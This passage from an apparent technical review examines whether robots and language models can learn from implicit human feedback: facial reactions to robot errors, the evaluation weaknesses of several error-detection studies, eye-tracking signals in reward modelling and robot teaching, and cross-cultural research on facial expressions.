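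Even so, a robot can't infer much from a smile. The percentages correspond to 26 errors that made someone smile and 24 interactions in which someone smiled for another reason. If each of those 24 interactions contained only one such smile, about half of all smiles were reactions to errors. People surely smiled more often than that, which would make the share lower.

The 97.67% is the probability of a reaction given an error. A robot needs the probability of an error given a reaction, which also depends on how rare errors are and how often people appear to react when there is no error. The recordings last 211 minutes, or about 1,266 ten-second stretches, and only 43 of these would contain the start of an error. A detector that caught 42 of the errors but also gave a false alarm in 10% of the other stretches would raise about 122 false alarms, so roughly three in four of its alarms would be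 wrong. For half of its alarms to be correct, it would have to give false alarms in fewer than 3.5% of those other stretches.

Grimacing, freezing and helping look like better evidence, because the coders saw them only during errors. However, a detector that relied on grimaces alone would have missed 34 of the 43 errors. Helping is almost bound to coincide with errors, since people help a robot when they can see that something has gone wrong. And 39 interactions are too few to rule out other reasons for grimacing at a coffee robot.

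Much of the unrelated behaviour had obvious causes that a camera pointed at one face would miss. People smiled and talked in response to their companions, passers-by and phones as well as the robot. Someone filmed the robot in 44% of interactions, which suggests that people were also reacting to its novelty.

Groups made errors easier to detect in some ways and harder in others. Every group member reacted to errors in some way, which was not true of people on their own. Group members also volunteered details about what had gone wrong in 22 of the 23 errors that occurred in groups, compared with 3 of the 20 errors that people saw alone. One participant who received a cup without coffee said "hmm hot water", which identifies the fault far better than any facial expression. Such remarks could serve as reference labels for the accompanying facial expressions. But groups also produced about 40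 times as much irrelevant talk per minute as single users, and only 14 times as much useful talk.

People also disagreed with the researchers about what counted as an error. Some treated three of the arm's intended behaviours as mistakes: gripping cups tightly, taking two cups at once to protect people from the heat, and pulling hard on the capsule dispenser. A detector trained on the official error log would learn to ignore these people's reactions, but a robot meant to please its users may need to learn from them. The 2025 ERR@HRI challenge, a competition in detecting robot errors, scored errors from the system's perspective separately from errors as users experienced them.

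Stiber and colleagues conclude that a robot has to interpret reactions in context, for example by checking where a person is looking. There is some laboratory evidence that this works. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) tested a live detector with 28 people. The detector combined facial action units and speech with the user's feedback and information about the error, and it found errors faster than a conventional system that reacted only afterwards. This result supports using reactions as one source of evidence among several, but it doesn't show how well they would work alone.

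### When people come to expect mistakes

Reactions in the hallway changed as people learned what the robot was like. In nine of the thirteen interactions with more than one error, someone stepped in to help. In six, people lost interest and looked at their phones, read the consent form or walked away. A detector that relies on each new error provoking a stronger reaction would work on the people who helped but fail on those who lost interest.

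One mistake could also cause several reactions. In one case the arm dropped a capsule on the floor, went through the motion of putting it into the machine, closed the lid and brewed plain water. The first response was "Oh no", and later someone explained that the machine was unlikely to brew coffee without a capsule. Of the 22 errors that the robot didn't correct straight away, 14 drew at least one further reaction, usually a more explicit one.

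Repeat visitors produced the hardest cases for an error detector. Three of the seven reacted when an error they had seen before did not happen. One said "oh it worked this time", and another leaned in, smiled and gave a thumbs up. Within single visits, when the robot spoiled the first coffee of an order and got the second one right, people also reacted at the step where the mistake had occurred. A program that had learned to link reactions at that step with errors would have marked the correctly made coffee as an error.

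In *RFM-HRI*, Batra, Pioldi and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal with a robotic crash cart, the trolley that holds emergency supplies in a hospital. The cart used speech and lights to guide 41 people to items they needed, while a hidden operator made it misunderstand requests, respond late or suggest the wrong drawer. People reported confusion, annoyance and frustration after these failures, and relief, confidence and surprise after successes. Surprise, which might otherwise signal an error, probably followed success here because four of each person's five trials were failures and people had stopped expecting the cart to succeed. Over repeated failures, confusion became less common and frustration more common.

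The detectors in the following experiments mostly receive a face and a label, with no record of what the person had come to expect.

### Near-perfect scores on familiar faces

Researchers have turned to video to train detectors on more than a few dozen errors. Bremers, Parreira and colleagues (2023), in *The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI*, paid people online to watch 46 short clips while their webcams recorded them. Forty clips showed robots or humans failing at something, and six showed a task going well. The dataset has 2,452 recordings of 54 people. Some laughed at accidents that worried others, some reacted before a wobbling robot fell, and some never reacted.

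Despite this variety, a small neural network given one still image at a time scored between 90% and 95%, depending on how the researchers labelled the images. It is hard to see how single images could be enough for such high scores when people react so differently and some don't react.

In a follow-up experiment, *A Study on Domain Generalization for Failure Detection through Human Reactions*, Parreira, Gowdru Lingaraju and colleagues (2024) recorded 29 people online and 30 in a laboratory as they watched the same 30 videos, ten of them without a failure. They adapted ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network, to label each frame of the recordings as a reaction to failure or as neutral. For the within-person test, they shuffled all the frames and set some aside, so the same people appeared in training and testing. For the unseen-person test, they set aside all the frames of some people.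 They also tested each network on the recordings from the other setting.

| Training recordings | Same people, same setting | New people, same setting | New people, other setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 99.5% | 48.1% | 43.1% |
| Laboratory | 99.1% | 54.7% | 55.7% |

About 58% of the frames were neutral, so a program that labeled every frame "neutral" would have scored about 58%, higher than the networks scored on any group of new people.

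The most likely explanation for the 99% is that the networks recognised recordings instead of reactions. These tests used 15 frames per second, and neighbouring frames of a person watching a screen are almost identical. If one goes into the training data and the next into the test, the network can match them by the person's shirt, the lamp behind them or the angle of their head, and return the stored label without having learned what a reaction looks like. The effect of the frame rate supports this explanation. The online network scored 95.4% on familiar people with five frames per second and 99.9% with 30, though the additional frames were mostly near-copies. Parreira and colleagues attribute the improvement to more data, but the extra data covered the same few minutes.

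In the unseen-person version, the online network got 90% of frames right for the people it had trained on and 50% for the new people used to tune it, which is direct evidence of memorising.

### A competition on unseen people

*ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that rules out this shortcut, because nobody appears in both the training and the test data. The 2024 and 2025 editions gave entrants ready-made measurements of faces and voices from people talking to robots or voice assistants. The 2026 edition supplied raw webcam video.

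Its first track used 1,645 recordings of 45 people from the BAD dataset. Entrants trained their programs on 36 people and had to classify whether each recording of the other nine showed someone watching a failure or a successful task. The second track used a dataset called Bad Idea, in which 29 people watched scenes that stopped just before the outcome, such as a robot about to jump, and predicted whether they would end well or badly. Entrants had to infer each prediction from about two seconds of the person's face, with 23 people for training and six for testing. The reference label was the person's own explicit answer, even if it turned out to be wrong. A robot could use a program that did this well to detect when someone expects an accident and stop before it happens.

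The first test set had 283 failure recordings and 43 successful ones. Always answering "failure" would be correct for 283 of 326, an accuracy of 87%, without looking at a single face. The organisers therefore ranked entries by macro F1, which gives both kinds of recording equal weight. For one class, say "failure", precision is the share of "failure" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of real failures that the program finds. F1 combines them:

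F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. The program that always answers "failure" has a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 1 on failures, which gives an F1 of 0.93. Its F1 on successful tasks is 0 because it never answers "success". Its macro F1 is therefore about 0.46.

The organisers' own baseline, a neural network, scored 0.502. This is slightly better than always answering "failure", but a program that gave that answer at random 87% of the time would also score about 0.50. The baseline's published scores imply that it recognised 4 of the 43 successful tasks and mislabelled 24 failures as successes. Its plain accuracy was therefore about 81%, lower than if it had always answered "failure". On average, it gave its first correct "failure" answer 8.8% of the way into a recording, or in under a second and a half. But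 a program that answers "failure" to nearly everything will give that answer early, and it may well be counted as correct before anything has gone wrong in the video.

The second track used AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Given one recording of a person who predicted a bad outcome and one of a person who predicted a good outcome, AUC is the probability that the program gives the first a higher score for "bad". Perfect ordering gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Unlike F1, AUC doesn't depend on the cutoff the program uses to choose between the two answers. The baseline scored 0.564, so it ordered about 56% of such pairs correctly. This is weak evidence of any signal, because with 180 test recordings luck alone would often move the score by 0.04 in either direction, and all the recordings came from six people.

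Nine teams signed up for the challenge. Three submitted valid models, and each beat the baseline in at least one track. The challenge paper doesn't give their scores, and a team could beat these baselines while doing little better than guessing.

The BAD track was also hard for reasons unrelated to new faces. Its "failure" labels depended on the video shown, even if the person watching showed no visible reaction. The scoring took a majority vote over short windows from the whole recording, including the time before the accident. A program could therefore correctly detect a brief wince near the end and still misclassify the recording.

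### A camera under the chin

Raw images contain a lot besides the face, so extracting the facial movements first may help. Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025), in *Why the face?*, tried this with a webcam and with a neckband whose two infrared cameras film the chin and cheeks from below. A network converted the neckband's images into 52 measures of facial movement and three head angles. The researchers processed the webcam images with OpenFace, the toolkit also used for the EMPATHIC videos. They showed 30 people ten videos of human failures, ten of robot failures and ten without a failure, and obtained usable recordings from 25 of them.

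| Input to the detector | Unseen-person test | Within-person test |
|---|---|---|
| Neckband measurements | 65.8% | 84.7% |
| Webcam measurements | 60.6% | 78.8% |
| None (always "neutral") | about 58% | about 58% |

Networks that used the raw images scored only 53.0% with the neckband and 51.5% with the webcam on new people, so extracting movements helped. The neckband's 65.8% is the best result on new people from these video-watching studies, but its face tracker had already been fitted to the test participants, even though the error detector had not been trained on them. Before the videos, every participant spent about five minutes copying facial movements, and the researchers used these recordings to tune the tracker. A stranger walking up to a robot would not have gone through this. The webcam system had no such preparation, and its 60.6% is barely better than always answering "neutral".

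The within-person results may be weaker evidence for fitting detectors to individuals than they appear. Each detector trained on only 5% of one person's data, or about 15 seconds, but Parreira and colleagues picked those 15 seconds at random from the whole session, an average of half a second from each of the 30 videos. They labelled all frames from a successful task "neutral" and all the frames they used from a failure video "error". A detector that could recognise a recording from that half second could therefore label the rest of it correctly. Using facial measurements removes cues such as the lamp and the shirt, but a person's posture and resting expression can also stay much the same for the length of a video.

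These results can't count as independent support for the 2024 study either. The laboratory volunteers in the two papers match in number, gender, average age and age range, so they are probably the same people.

### From one error to the next

A detector for daily home use would need to learn from someone's reactions to a robot's past mistakes and then recognise new ones. Liu, Parreira and Ju (2025), in *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions*, come closer to testing this. They used recordings of 26 people whose robot failed three times in a row during a conversation. In their earlier study of the same people, confusion gave way to visible frustration, with pursed lips, raised eyebrows and an impatient tone.

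The researchers trained a separate model for each person. These models distinguished the time before any error from the time after one with 93.5% accuracy, and models with four labels (no error, first, second and third) reached 84.1%. The researchers again shuffled the data before dividing it for training and testing. Everything before the first error was labelled "no error" and everything after it "error", so a model could succeed by detecting any change over time, such as the person slumping in the chair or the sunlight shifting, without any information about the robot.

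In another, more informative test, Liu and colleagues trained each model on the neutral period and the reaction to the first error, then tested it on the second and third errors and the remaining neutral frames. Average accuracy fell to 74.0%, with a standard deviation between people of nearly 15 percentage points, so for some of them the model must have been close to guessing. They attribute the fall to small differences in how people respond to later errors, which fits the shift from confusion to frustration. They did not test any model on people whose data it had not been trained on.

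The most encouraging result on new people comes from the crash cart recordings. In *REPAIR-Bench*, Pioldi, Batra and colleagues (2026) trained models to label each three-second window as before or after the robot's failure, using only facial movements and head position. A model that treated every trial separately had a macro F1 of 0.68 on people outside the training data. One that carried information forward from a person's earlier trials reached 0.80, and its estimate of the failure time was typically about three seconds off. If this holds up, a robot could begin with a general detector and improve it by watching a new person for a few minutes, without a calibration session.

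The figure would probably be lower in practice. The researchers tried many designs and used the same held-out people to decide when to stop training and which version to keep, so the test favours whatever happened to suit those people. "After the failure" always comes late in a trial, so a model can improve its score somewhat just by tracking time. Each person also had exactly one successful trial, so a model with a memory could learn that a second success never follows the first. Adding summaries of earlier trials to the basic model raised its score by only 0.01, even though the summaries included the true outcomes, which makes it harder to tell what the better model gained from its memory.

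### How much accuracy a new person costs

In the neck-camera study, accuracy fell by 18 or 19 percentage points when the system moved from a familiar person to a new one. In the 2024 study, which used raw images, it fell by between 44 and 51 points. The larger drop is weak evidence of how much people differ, because a score of 99% on shuffled frames mostly measures how well a network recognises a recording. The smaller drop is probably inflated for the same reason. On new people, the neck-camera system scored between 3 and 8 points higher than a constant answer would, and the 2024 system did no better than a constant answer.

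The 2024 study compared the effects of new people and new settings. Its laboratory network scored 54.7% on new people in the laboratory and 55.7% on people recorded at home. The network was already close to guessing on new people in the laboratory, so different webcams and lighting could hardly lower its score further. The setting may still matter, because a detector that worked on new people in the laboratory might fail in a home.

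None of the studies separates the effect of a new person from the effect of a new event. In the within-person tests, the familiar person was also reacting to a familiar event, and the training data often included a frame recorded a moment earlier. Liu and colleagues kept the person the same and changed the event, and accuracy fell by about 19 points, as much as it did for new people in the neck-camera study. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the similarity suggests that individual differences may account for less of the gap than they seem to. In the video studies, the new people watched the same videos as the people in the training data, so those tests don't show how accurate detection would be when both the person and the mistake are new.

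Training on too few people may also limit how well these detectors work on strangers. None of them was trained on more than 36 people when tested on someone new. By contrast, the museum study with Super Mario had 498 trainers and reached 66% to 78% on new ones. Those visitors were teaching deliberately, which must have helped, but a few dozen people may still be too few to cover the ways people react. Researchers could check this by training on 10, 20 and 40 people and seeing whether accuracy on strangers keeps rising.

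A better within-person test would hold back whole videos. The researchers would train one detector on a person's reactions to 20 of the 30 videos and another on other people's reactions to the same 20, then test both on that person's reactions to the remaining ten. If the personal detector did clearly better, a short calibration session would be worth the user's time. If both did badly, the problem would be the variety of errors, which learning more about the user's face would not solve.

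## Eye movements as a training signal for language models and robots

Some people in the video studies never visibly reacted to a mistake. Eye movements are harder to withhold, because nobody can read an answer or compare two pictures without making them. Researchers have used them to train language models, mainly to predict which of two answers people prefer, and to show robots which objects matter in a task. But studies that recorded people's gaze have conflicting results even on whether people look longer at what they like or what they dislike.

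### What an eye tracker records

An eye tracker estimates many times per second which point on a screen someone is looking at, and software groups these estimates into fixations. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) counted a fixation whenever the gaze stayed within one degree of visual angle for at least 100 milliseconds. The eye jumps between fixations and takes in no visual information during these jumps.

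In reading studies, software assigns each fixation to a word. It can then calculate how long the first fixation on a word lasted, how many fixations the word received, and the total reading time, including later returns to the word. Go-past time is the sum of all fixations from when the eye first lands on a word until it moves past it to the right, including those on earlier text.

These measures don't record why the eye stopped. Readers spend longer on long words, and they slow down and go back when a sentence is ungrammatical. They may also linger on a claim because it interests or surprises them, or because they disagree with it. Suppose a chatbot writes that a certain mushroom is safe to eat raw. The tracker could record the same two seconds for an expert who stops at the sentence because it is wrong and a beginner who stops because it is exactly what she wanted to know.

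### GazeReward and its predicted readers

Chatbot developers often train a reward model, which gives each answer a score meant to reflect how much people like it. In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) proposed GazeReward, a method that adds gaze information to such models.

An ordinary reward model starts as a language model. The developers replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, *r*, and train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt. People have marked one answer in each pair as better. The model turns the two scores into a probability:

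P(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*<sub>A</sub>) / (exp(*r*<sub>A</sub>) + exp(*r*<sub>B</sub>))

The training loss is the negative log of the probability the model gives to the answer people preferred. If the model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2, it gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. The loss is 0.31 if people preferred A and 1.31 if they preferred B, so training raises the scores of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

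GazeReward keeps the same loss but also supplies reading measures for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A small network converts these measures into vectors the same size as the language model's text vectors. GazeReward then either puts the gaze vectors in front of the text, between special markers, or adds each one to its token's vector.

They tested this on two public collections of rated answers, OASST1 and HelpSteer2, with three language models of seven or eight billion parameters. Accuracy is the share of unseen pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, so guessing would give 50%.

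| Collection | Base model | Without gaze | Best version with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% | 70.2% |
| OASST1 | Llama 3 8B | 65.5% | 71.5% |
| OASST1 | Mistral 7B | 66.3% | 71.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 54.7% | 62.3% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 62.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 58.7% |

The last column shows the best of three or six versions, which slightly overstates the gains, but on average every version beat its baseline. The test sets are small. The rise from 65.9% to 70.2% amounts to about 18 more correct pairs out of 416, and the rise from 53.3% to 62.4% to about 33 out of 364. The largest reported gain, 47% on a separate benchmark, is relative to a Mistral baseline that scored 41.2%, which is worse than guessing.

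No one tracked anybody's eyes on these answers. Two existing programs predicted the gaze from the text. Other researchers had built these programs from recordings of people reading English in earlier studies, with between 12 and 84 participants each. The predicted gaze is therefore a function of the text alone, and two annotators who disagree about an answer get identical values. In symbols, if *g* = *f*(text), then

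P(preference | text, *g*) = P(preference | text)

Predicted gaze can still help a reward model. GazeReward's model had only about 6,000 pairs to learn from, and the gaze predictor adds knowledge from other data about which words slow readers down and which they skip. That may help the reward model weigh the words. But predicted gaze can't show how a particular annotator reacted, so GazeReward uses no implicit feedback from the people whose preferences it predicts.

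The gain might not come from the gaze values. The baseline had no gaze input, so the gain could come from having an extra input and an extra network to train. A stricter control would feed in gaze that belongs to a different text. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) includes a similar control for a model that answers questions about images. Shuffling the gaze recordings between examples reduced the match between the model and human gaze from 1.04 bits per fixation to 0.01, but accuracy only fell from 55.9% to 55.8%.

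*Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) improved GazeReward by spreading each word's predicted reading time over its neighbours, since readers also take in text around where they are looking. On OASST1, accuracy with Llama 3 8B rose from 69.2% to 74.8%. A version that spread the time equally to both sides reached 74.2%, so most of the gain came from smoothing. Across six runs that differed only in their random starting values, the original GazeReward's accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points, about as large as the gains in the OASST1 rows above, each of which is based on three runs. The standard deviation was only about one point when the gaze vectors were added to the text vectors.

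Predicted gaze may also reduce the computation needed for training. *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling* (Galliamov, Titov and Pershin, 2025) used it in reward models and to divide the reward for a whole answer among its tokens. Training converged faster, with equal or slightly better performance.

### What recorded gaze adds

Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, recorded the eye movements of 24 people as they read answers from OASST1. All the participants had at least a master's degree from an institution that taught in English. Each read 30 pairs of answers, one answer at a time, rated the answers and chose the better one in each pair.

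People looked slightly longer per word at the rejected answers and fixated on their words more often. The difference in total reading time per word was about a fifth of a standard deviation. If the differences followed a normal distribution, the rejected answer would have had the longer time per word in about 58% of pairs. The signal is weak, and it may partly reflect length, because preferred answers had many more words and people may skim long texts.

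"Rejected" here also refers to the labels in the original dataset, so the study compared the readers' gaze with other people's preferences, even though the readers had stated their own. The readers probably disagreed with the original annotators sometimes, so the link between someone's gaze and their own preference could be stronger than the published figure.

The researchers ran one of GazeReward's two predictors on the same answers. The difference in total reading time shrank from 0.20 to 0.12 standard deviations, and it was no longer significant among pairs classed as unanimous. The predicted gaze evidently lost much of the weak signal about preference in real readers' eye movements.

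With images, the pattern was reversed. Papadopoulos and colleagues showed 30 people a text prompt with two AI-generated pictures side by side, 60 times each, and asked which picture they preferred and how confident they were. On average, people looked at the picture they chose for 2.30 seconds and at the other for 2.13, and they returned to the chosen one more often. Their gaze began to shift towards it about a second before they pressed the key, and when they pressed it they were looking at that picture about 80% of the time.

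In this study's test on new people, a simple classifier that used the gaze measures, but not where the person looked last, predicted choices with 68% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the face-based error detectors did worse on new people. The last look alone gave 76% accuracy, but it is less useful because it comes just before the person presses a key that gives the same information more reliably. Someone who reads a single answer and isn't asked to choose may show no such shift in gaze.

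Gaze also indicated how confident people were in their choices. They switched between the pictures 0.38 times per second when they were unsure and 0.31 times when they were sure. A classifier that counted the switches distinguished confident choices from other choices with 66% accuracy, compared with 55% for always giving the more common answer. Developers could use this to give less weight to hesitant judgements, without needing to know whether a long look means approval.

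Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, tracked gaze outside the laboratory with ordinary webcams. They hired 59 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to ask chatbots about topics from Wikipedia. In the main task, two answers appeared side by side. The website recorded mouse and gaze positions about ten times per second, and users then said which answer they preferred, so the gaze data and the preference label came from the same person.

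Language models that saw only the text predicted these preferences with 53% to 56% accuracy. A classifier that used the 50 most informative measures, most of them from the mouse and gaze recordings, reached 64%. But the researchers chose those 50 using all the data, including the preferences they then tested the classifier on, so the 61% it reached with every measure is probably the fairer figure. The paper doesn't state that the classifier was tested on different users from those it was trained on, and 27 people did 80% of the tasks, so neither figure can be taken as its accuracy on new users.

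Mouse data helped the classifier predict preferences more than gaze did. Removing gaze lowered its accuracy from 64% to 63%, while removing the mouse data lowered it to 61%. Chang and colleagues then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models and had another model grade the answers out of 10. Scores improved by an average of 0.35 points when the predictions used mouse data without gaze, 0.19 with both, and 0.11 with gaze but no mouse data. Webcam gaze data is noisy, and the researchers suspect that the classifier had fitted the noise.

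They also found that people tended to spend more time on the answers they liked and to read further into them. This can be consistent with the OASST-ETC result, though the two seem to conflict, because a reader who abandons a bad answer halfway spends less time on it in total, even if she struggled with every word she read. Whether longer reading indicates a better or worse answer depends on whether the researcher measures time per word or time per answer, and perhaps also on whether people see the options together or in turn. Applying the rule "longer means better" from the images to reading time per word would therefore have got the sign wrong.

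### Grammar, where the task fixes the sign

A long look is easier to interpret when the task leaves few reasons for it. Bondar, Reich and Jäger (2025), in *AlEYEgnment*, used recordings of 38 people reading 153 pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair was grammatical and the other wasn't, and each person read only one of the two. The researchers trained a language model with direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model and directly makes preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones. They added a gaze term to the loss:

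extra loss = cos(*h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>0</sub>) × ‖*g*<sub>1</sub> − *g*<sub>0</sub>‖

Here *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>0</sub> are the model's internal representations of the two sentences, and *g*<sub>1</sub> and *g*<sub>0</sub> are lists of reading measures. The cosine is high when the representations are similar. Training therefore penalizes the model for representing two sentences similarly when people read them very differently. During testing, the model received only text.

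| Training | Accuracy on sentences like those in training | Accuracy on other kinds of sentence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 72.9% |
| Preference pairs, text only | 72.6% | 67.2% |
| Pairs plus similarity penalty, no gaze | 76.2% | 73.7% |
| Pairs plus similarity penalty weighted by gaze | 80.2% | 79.3% |
| The same, with gaze averaged over readers | 79.8% | 78.2% |

Using gaze added 4 to 6 points here. The formula uses the size of the difference between two reading patterns but not its direction, so nobody had to decide whether a long look is good or bad. That information came from explicit labels marking which sentence was grammatical.

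The size of the difference is a rough measure, though, because nobody read both versions of a sentence, so *g*<sub>1</sub> and *g*<sub>0</sub> always came from different people. If one of them read slowly, the difference would be large even for two equally good sentences. Averaging over readers should remove much of this noise, yet it slightly lowered accuracy. When the researchers used only counts, such as the number of fixations, averaging lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points. Data from individual readers may contain information that the average loses. A simpler explanation is that the unaveraged version drew 20 pairs of readers for each pair of sentences and so had more varied examples to train on.

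In *The Pupil Becomes the Master*, Kiegeland, Reich and colleagues (2024) had earlier used eye-tracking feedback to build preference pairs for the same training method. Their task, getting a model to write text with a given sentiment, was also narrow.

### Gaze that points at something

Gaze is less ambiguous when a system uses it only to find out what someone is attending to, and not whether they like what they see. *EyeMulator* (2025) used recordings of 27 programmers' eye movements to give more weight in training to the parts of code they had focused on. *EyeLLM* (Singh, Torrance and Chukharev, 2025) studied where writers look back in their own text when they pause, as a clue to what they mean to write next.

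Robot teaching uses gaze in the same way. Suppose a teacher shows a robot how to lay a table and puts a spoon between a plate and a bowl. The demonstration fits both "put it to the right of the plate" and "put it to the left of the bowl", but if the bowl is moved, these rules can put the spoon in different places. If the teacher kept checking the plate while placing the spoon, they more likely meant the first rule.

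*Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning* (Saran, Short and colleagues, 2019) studied people who taught a robot either by guiding its arm or by demonstrating on video. Adding the teachers' gaze improved the robot's recognition of the steps in a longer task by up to 6%, and its inference of the reward and the resulting behaviour in a single-step task by up to 67%. Both figures are best cases from small proof-of-concept methods. The larger gain makes sense because a single demonstration often leaves it unclear which object matters, and gaze can show which one does.

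More recently, *Look, Focus, Act* (Chuang et al., 2025) recorded operators' eye movements while they controlled robot arms. The robot learned to process the area around the point of gaze in detail and the rest of the image coarsely. This greatly reduced computation and made the robot less sensitive to distracting backgrounds. When the robot works alone, it has to predict where a person would look, much as GazeReward does with text.

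In all these cases, the teacher is assumed to be doing the task properly, so the demonstration serves as the example of good behavior and gaze only narrows down which part of it matters. If the robot acts and the teacher watches, her gaze becomes ambiguous again. She may stare at a cup because it is the right object or because the robot is about to knock it over. If she looks at the robot's face, norms of eye contact also influence her gaze.

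### Calibrating the tracker and calibrating the interpretation

Before a recording, participants usually look at a series of dots, and the software learns to match images of their eyes to the dots' known positions. The software can then determine where each person is looking, but not what the look means.

Even the location of a reader's gaze is uncertain. Papadopoulos and colleagues calibrated with nine dots, checked with seven more, and found an average error of 0.76 degrees, or about 8 millimetres at their viewing distance of 60 centimetres. This hardly matters for large pictures, but in a paragraph it can put a fixation on the wrong word or line. *The impact of the pupil size artifact on pupil-based eye tracking* (2026) reports a further error of up to 2 degrees, or about 2 centimetres at the same distance, when the pupil changes size while the eye stays still. Pupils widen with mental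 effort as well as in dim light, so a strong reaction to one word could make the tracker record a look at another.

OASST-ETC corrected for some of these errors. It had participants look at a cross before each answer and shifted the recording if this brought the fixations closer to the words. It also assumed that the reader was still on the same line if a fixation seemed to land on another line but was further to the right than the one before. This is usually sensible for English, but it would also erase a real jump, as when a reader skips down the page to check a claim. The rule would need reversing for Arabic or Hebrew.

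Even a perfect tracker would record the same two seconds for the mushroom expert and the beginner. Researchers calibrate the tracker with dots, and they need reference labels to calibrate the interpretation of its recordings. They could ask a reader which answer she prefers in each of a few dozen pairs, then check whether she looked longer at the answers she chose. Chang and colleagues had the data for a crude version of this, but their classifier's predictions didn't improve when they added which of the five most active users had produced each recording. Either these users' habits were similar enough that the added information didn't help, or 695 comparisons were too few for the classifier to learn each user's habits separately.

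The second explanation seems more likely, since the users read in very different ways. Some read steadily to the end, some read partway and then went back to earlier parts, and some barely read the answers. A short look from someone in the last group is weak evidence about the answer.

### Language and reading skill

Eye movements during reading reveal a good deal about the reader. Bolliger (2024) lists studies that used them to detect dyslexia and to predict how well people understand a text or know a language. *Predicting Native Language from Gaze* (Berzak, Nakamura and colleagues, 2017) showed that the eye movements of people reading English as a second language can be used to predict their first language. This is useful for language teachers, but anyone inferring preference from gaze has to separate its effect from these other influences.

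Suppose a fluent reader spends 0.25 seconds on a typical word and 0.40 seconds on words in a passage she finds dubious. A second reader is still learning English and spends 0.40 seconds on every word. A system fitted to the first reader would label the second as doubting everything. Comparing each person with their own average would fix this mistake, but the system could still label slow reading as doubt when the reader is pleased, because the learner may slow down most at an unfamiliar word in an answer she likes.

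Reading patterns also differ between languages. In the OASST-ETC recordings, longer words took more time to read, with an average correlation of 0.43. Finnish and Turkish can express in one word what takes several in English, so a system trained on English could misclassify normal reading times per word in those languages as hesitation. Readers of English take in about 14 or 15 letters to the right of where they are looking but only 3 or 4 to the left. Lee and colleagues' model learned a similar asymmetry on two of its three English datasets, but this would presumably be the wrong way round for Hebrew, which is read from right to left.

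GazeReward avoids these differences by using predicted eye movements instead of recording real readers. More than 13,500 volunteers around the world helped to create OASST1, in 35 languages, but the researchers kept only the English part because their gaze predictors had been trained only on English. Many of those volunteers were probably reading English as a second language, yet the method predicts the same eye movements for everyone who reads a given text. Jakobi, Reich and colleagues (2026) describe a growing number of reading datasets that cover more languages and more varied readers, often with information about the participants' backgrounds or test results. Such data can show how a second-language reader's normal pace differs from a native speaker's. The datasets would also have to record which chatbot answers readers preferred to show what either of them thinks of an answer.

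## Experiments on facial expressions across cultures

Psychologists have compared facial expressions across cultures since the 1960s, mostly to find out whether all humans share a set of emotional expressions. Some experiments test whether people in different places make the same face in the same situation (production). Others test whether observers in different places interpret a given face the same way (recognition).

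People in different cultures can recognise the same expression but make it in different situations. Suppose hosts in one town smile when a guest breaks a cup, to put the guest at ease, and hosts in another town frown. People in both towns may still agree that a smiling face in a photograph looks friendly. But a robot that learned in the second town to expect frowns after breakages would misread the hosts in the first.

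A reaction mapping learns from the faces people make, so it depends on how people produce expressions. How they recognize expressions matters if people label the training data, or if a designer decides in advance that a certain face counts as "happy", as Arakawa and colleagues did. Yet Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues note in *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (2026) that most cross-cultural studies have examined recognition. They found only 21 that compared production.

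### Choosing a face to fit a story

The best-known recognition experiments took place in Papua New Guinea, where Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen looked for observers who couldn't have learned Western expressions from films or magazines. In 1971 they published results from 189 adults and 130 children of the Fore, a people with very little outside contact. Each participant heard a translated story, such as one about a man looking at something that smells bad, and picked the matching face from two or three photographs. The Fore usually picked the face that Americans associated with the story's emotion, though the adults had trouble telling fear from surprise.

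This answer format makes the task easier. Someone who could tell only pleasant faces from unpleasant ones would get every happy story right. If the story was about a bad smell and the choices were a disgusted, a smiling and a sad face, that person would rule out the smile and be right half the time by guessing, instead of a third. The Fore did better than this for most emotions, so they must have recognised more than pleasantness. But the stories also helped. Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014) argue in *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal* that a story about a smell calls up knowledge of what people do in that situation. A participant could pick the wrinkled nose because it suits a bad smell, without thinking of it as a sign of disgust.

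Gendron and colleagues counted six earlier experiments that compared Western observers with people from remote cultures. Four supplied emotion words or stories and found strong agreement. The other two used methods without these prompts, such as letting people name the faces freely, and found no universal pattern.

Ekman and Friesen also asked Fore participants to show how they would look if, for example, their child had died, and Americans recognised these faces with high accuracy. But the faces were posed, so they show what people think will communicate grief. Real grief may look different, just as real frustration looked different from acted frustration in the experiment by Hoque and colleagues.

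In 2002 Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady published a meta-analysis of many studies of emotion recognition. People recognised emotions from other cultures more often than chance, but did better with faces from their own national, ethnic or regional group. This in-group advantage was smaller between groups that had more contact with each other. One explanation is that expressions have something like dialects, small differences of style that build up among people who interact. *Vocal communication across cultures* describes this theory and adds that such differences must have limits, since a frown will probably never come to work as a smile.

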